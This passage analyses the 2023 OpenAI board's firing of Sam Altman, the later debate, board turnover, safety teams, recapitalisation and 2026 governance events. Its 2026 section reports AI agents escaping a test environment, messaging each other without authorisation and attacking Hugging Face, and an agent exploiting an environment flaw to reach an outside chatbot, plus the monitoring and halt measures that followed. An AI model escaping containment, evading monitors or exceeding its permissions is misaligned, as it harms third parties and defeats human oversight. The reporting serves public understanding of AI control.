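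OpenAI had told the public for years that a charity controlled it and could put the mission ahead of profit. Legislators who believed this had less reason to regulate the company, and safety researchers had less reason to worry about working there. People who see value in the firing argue that if the board's power was illusory, it was better for both groups to find out in 2023 than during an emergency involving a much more capable system.

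Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They wrote that their experience had persuaded them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they wanted governments to step in.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine. They rejected the former directors' account, cited the WilmerHale review, and said they had found Altman forthcoming in their own dealings with him. Their reply is weak evidence about 2023, since a chief executive who had just survived a dismissal would have every reason to be open with the new directors. It also does not address the general argument about profit.

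A better objection is that OpenAI was not the strongest test of board oversight. Its board had shrunk to six quarrelling members, prepared nobody for the firing, and refused to explain itself. Another company could avoid all three problems. But most AI companies also pay their staff partly in shares and need outside money for computing power, so even a better board would face employees and investors who stood to lose a lot of money by backing it.

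People also drew different lessons from the affair. Farrow thinks that by winning back his job, Altman helped spread the idea that the old board's kind of concern for safety had no place in a race for AGI. Anyone who drew that lesson would be less inclined to support regulation, so the failed ouster may have hardened opinion on both sides.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the boldest case for the ouster on 21 November 2023, while its outcome was still unknown. In *Dialogue on the Claim*, a discussion on LessWrong, he argued that the firing had reduced the risk of human extinction.

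Wentworth assumed that Altman and the employees keenest to race towards AGI were leaving for Microsoft, and he expected its bureaucracy to make them much less productive. He thought OpenAI might close, or survive with the more cautious staff and turn towards safety research. Either way, the company that had arguably led the race would drop out of it, which would give everyone more time. Wentworth thought this benefit easily outweighed any harm to effective altruism's reputation. He suspected that people in the movement exaggerated such harm because it pained them to see their group lose status.

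The other participant doubted that Microsoft would slow anyone down, because it had enormous resources and fewer people worried about AI risk, and might give Altman as much independence as it had given LinkedIn and GitHub. Wentworth asked how a damaged reputation could affect the chance of catastrophe. In reply, the other participant imagined researchers finding a way to make AI safer at some extra cost. Jan Leike might be convinced by the research but wary after the ouster, Sutskever might struggle to promote it among resentful colleagues, and some officials might avoid the researchers altogether. Wentworth asked how much more likely the weekend had made such an outcome, but the other participant declined to give a number. They agreed that much depended on how productive the OpenAI staff would be at Microsoft.

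Late that day, OpenAI announced Altman's reinstatement, which made the question moot. A note added at the end thirty-six hours after the discussion reads, "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly."

Wentworth's doubts about the reputational damage do not depend on Microsoft, and they are at least consistent with the lack of any measured collapse in public support for AI safety. But he argued only that the damage was small compared with a huge benefit. Without that benefit, even slight damage would make the ouster a net loss unless another benefit outweighed it.

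One commenter suggested that if Altman would never have accepted dismissal, the board had never really had any power over him, and it was good that the "fig leaf" was gone. Another replied that the board probably had some power, though not enough to decide the matter, and that this power was declining, so the firing might have been a sensible way to use what was left. The value of the attempt therefore depends partly on what the directors could have achieved by keeping their seats, and on how well their replacements have overseen Altman.

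## What became of OpenAI's board and its safety oversight

Since November 2023 OpenAI has replaced most of its directors, closed two safety teams, turned its business into a more conventional company and given a committee of directors the power to block a model's release. The failed firing may not have caused any of this. OpenAI already needed far more money for computing power in 2023, and Altman might have won control of the board that autumn without a firing if the other directors had agreed to remove Toner.

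### The directors since 2023

Altman's return left a board of three, which has since grown to eleven.

| Date | Change | Background of new directors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join Adam D'Angelo; Toner, McCauley, Sutskever, Altman and Brockman are out | Software; economics and government |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join; Altman returns | Medicine and philanthropy; law and media; consumer technology |
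| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who studies AI safety and robustness |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | Infrastructure investment |
| During 2025 | Simo leaves to run OpenAI's applications business; Summers resigns after the release of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein | |
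| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | Chief executives of the digital bank Nubank and the financial company BNY |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | AI alignment researcher |

Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, suggested that OpenAI may have appointed three women to its board in March 2024 in response to complaints that it had none. All three had held senior posts in large organisations, but none had worked on AI safety.

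Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, to testify in May 2026. She said she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, The Mendocino Voice reported. Of the old directors, Sutskever had led research on controlling advanced AI and Toner had studied AI policy. Campbell's worry was well founded for the first nine months, because nobody with comparable experience joined the board until Kolter did.

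Christiano, who later joined the board, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the now standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. When he joined the board, he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable (Ammon News, *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors*, 2026). The ouster evidently did not permanently keep people with such views off OpenAI's board.

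The failed firing directly caused the first turnover, because the departures were part of the deal that brought Altman back. Without the firing, Altman might still have removed Toner, but he needed Sutskever's vote and was losing it. The later appointments have more to do with business. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, discussed the arrival of Vélez and Vince alongside a possible stock market listing in 2027. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that both men also run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to be profiled on its website.

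### The safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Four people told The New Yorker that the team got 1 to 2 percent, which OpenAI disputes. The figures may not be directly comparable, since the pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power while the company's total supply kept growing.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team within days. Leike wrote on social media that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. That October OpenAI also dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Campbell belonged to it. The company offered its members other jobs, but she found none that would let her continue the work. (She is reported as dating both closures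 to the end of 2024, which is too late for the superalignment team.)

The ouster probably explains Sutskever's departure, since he had voted to fire Altman and then had to work for him. It explains Leike's departure less well, because he had called on the old board to resign and his public complaints were about products and computing power. Campbell likewise told the court that during her years at OpenAI the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products. Commercial pressure is therefore the better explanation for the closures, though the firing made them easier because it left the superalignment team without a leader on the board. No source shows that Altman closed either team in revenge.

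In August 2026 OpenAI put the compute cost of its new safety monitoring at 20 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This does not fulfil the 2023 pledge, because the monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by OpenAI's current models, while the superalignment team was looking for ways to control much more capable ones.

### A committee that can stop a release

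OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee later in May 2024, with Altman as a member. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have been responding to criticism over the departures of Sutskever and Leike. Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter became its chair.

The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when a model meets the company's standards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the committee oversees their decisions.

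Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is a better record of directors affecting OpenAI's products than anything known about the 2023 board, which learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed or for how long, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release the company badly wanted.

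Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. A committee that depends on the company for information has the same weakness as the old board, which depended mainly on Altman.

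### The recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and leave it to run charitable projects in areas such as health and education. OpenAI has its headquarters in California but is legally a Delaware corporation, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped the plan after they pressed it.

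The recapitalisation OpenAI completed in October 2025 was a compromise. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the result. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and held 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The company became a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The recapitalisation removed the limits on investors' returns and the nonprofit's claim to everything above them. The Foundation instead received a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could make the directors favour speed.

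The attorneys general attached conditions, which California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation and has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.
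- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.

Christiano now fills that second place. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee but be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The other nine Foundation directors, including Altman, sit on both boards, so when the Foundation supervises the company, most of its directors are overseeing a board they belong to.

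In 2023 the nonprofit's mission came before profit in every decision, but now it does so only in decisions about safety and security. The directors can also no longer decide by themselves when OpenAI has reached AGI. An independent panel must confirm it, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights until 2032 even after that confirmation, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. However, two state governments can now enforce specific safety promises, whereas the 2023 directors had no outside authority behind them when the staff and investors turned on them.

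Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told reporters that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delays partly counters this claim. But the ouster was the nonprofit's most forceful attempt to use its control, and it failed, which supports Weissman's view.

The failed firing probably made OpenAI's restructuring come sooner, but the company would probably have sought one anyway. It had already changed its structure in 2019 to raise money, and the cost of training models kept rising. Audacy, in a report based on Associated Press material, said that Altman's removal and return "kicked off" the effort. This is the clearest case of a source making the connection itself, but the report gives no evidence for it. Investors probably wanted firmer rights before putting in more money, having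 watched four directors nearly wipe out their holdings. The failed firing probably also removed the directors most likely to resist the change, although a board under Altman's control would hardly have resisted either.

### Who can dismiss Altman now

In 2023 a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. Since October 2025, dismissal has required two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. The trade newsletter Shopifreaks reported his findings in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). With the current board, six of eight directors would have to agree, so any three could block Altman's removal.

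The new rule would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023. Sutskever and Brockman were employees, so their votes would not have counted, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have dismissed Altman without Sutskever. Altman's main protection today is the size and make-up of the board. Six directors, most with careers in business or government, are less likely to act together in secret than three or four who had spent months comparing complaints.

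The Foundation could also remove Altman by replacing the company's directors with people willing to fire him. But most of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to replace themselves or their colleagues. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's board in any year by a two-thirds vote, so directors who turned against a popular chief executive might lose their seats.

OpenAI very likely wrote the two-thirds rule with November 2023 in mind. This is an inference, though, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has other reasons to want stable leadership.

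### The events of 2026

The new oversight faced its first serious challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way to exchange messages without OpenAI's authorisation, and around 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain, which assembled this chronology, could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs.

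On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models, the first time it had paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which committed the company to stop and work out safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

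A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. An agent in training had used a flaw in its environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the agent took two and a half hours. During this pause OpenAI also held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

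That September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, requires a safety review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and again from staff use to public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order.

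These pauses are the best evidence that OpenAI can still put safety ahead of speed. They set it back against competitors, and one followed from a written commitment. But they came after serious failures, and OpenAI had not prepared safeguards for a model as dangerous as Astra before it built one. The public explanations mention the framework and researchers' concerns, not an order from the directors. Nobody has linked the pauses to the ouster, and the models' behaviour is enough to explain them.

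At the start of October, during the aftermath of the second pause, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine it. He said the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

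OpenAI responded that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. The three fired employees denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the investigation's findings.

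The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. OpenAI has not ended it. On 16 November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The researchers' other fear, that colleagues would stop raising concerns, is harder to check. It also matters more to the directors, who need employees to tell them what the chief executive does not. In 2023, complaints from senior staff led the board to act.

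### Other companies

The ouster does not seem to have discredited safety-motivated governance at every AI company, since Anthropic has kept the Long-Term Benefit Trust it created before the ouster. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Fortune reported that the trust would elect a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly own company stock. Directors chosen this way could still dismiss Anthropic's chief executive.

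Anthropic's founders also have a good deal of protection. According to the filing, the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. They keep this control even if they give away most of their wealth, and lose it only if the number of them in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but amendments could change it. No source traces the founders' arrangement to Altman's ouster, and founders of technology companies had been giving themselves extra votes for many years before that, though founders who remembered November 2023 might well want such protection.

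In February 2026, Anthropic also rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The reasoning that Axios excerpted was about competition, specifically what happens when one developer pauses and others do not, rather than boardroom politics.

Governments have begun to add outside checks. Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors cannot fire a chief executive, but they don't need the staff's loyalty or the investors' money to do their job. Toner and McCauley had called for outside oversight in 2024, citing their own failure. The rogue agents of 2026 are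 a more likely reason for the accord than the events on OpenAI's board three years earlier.
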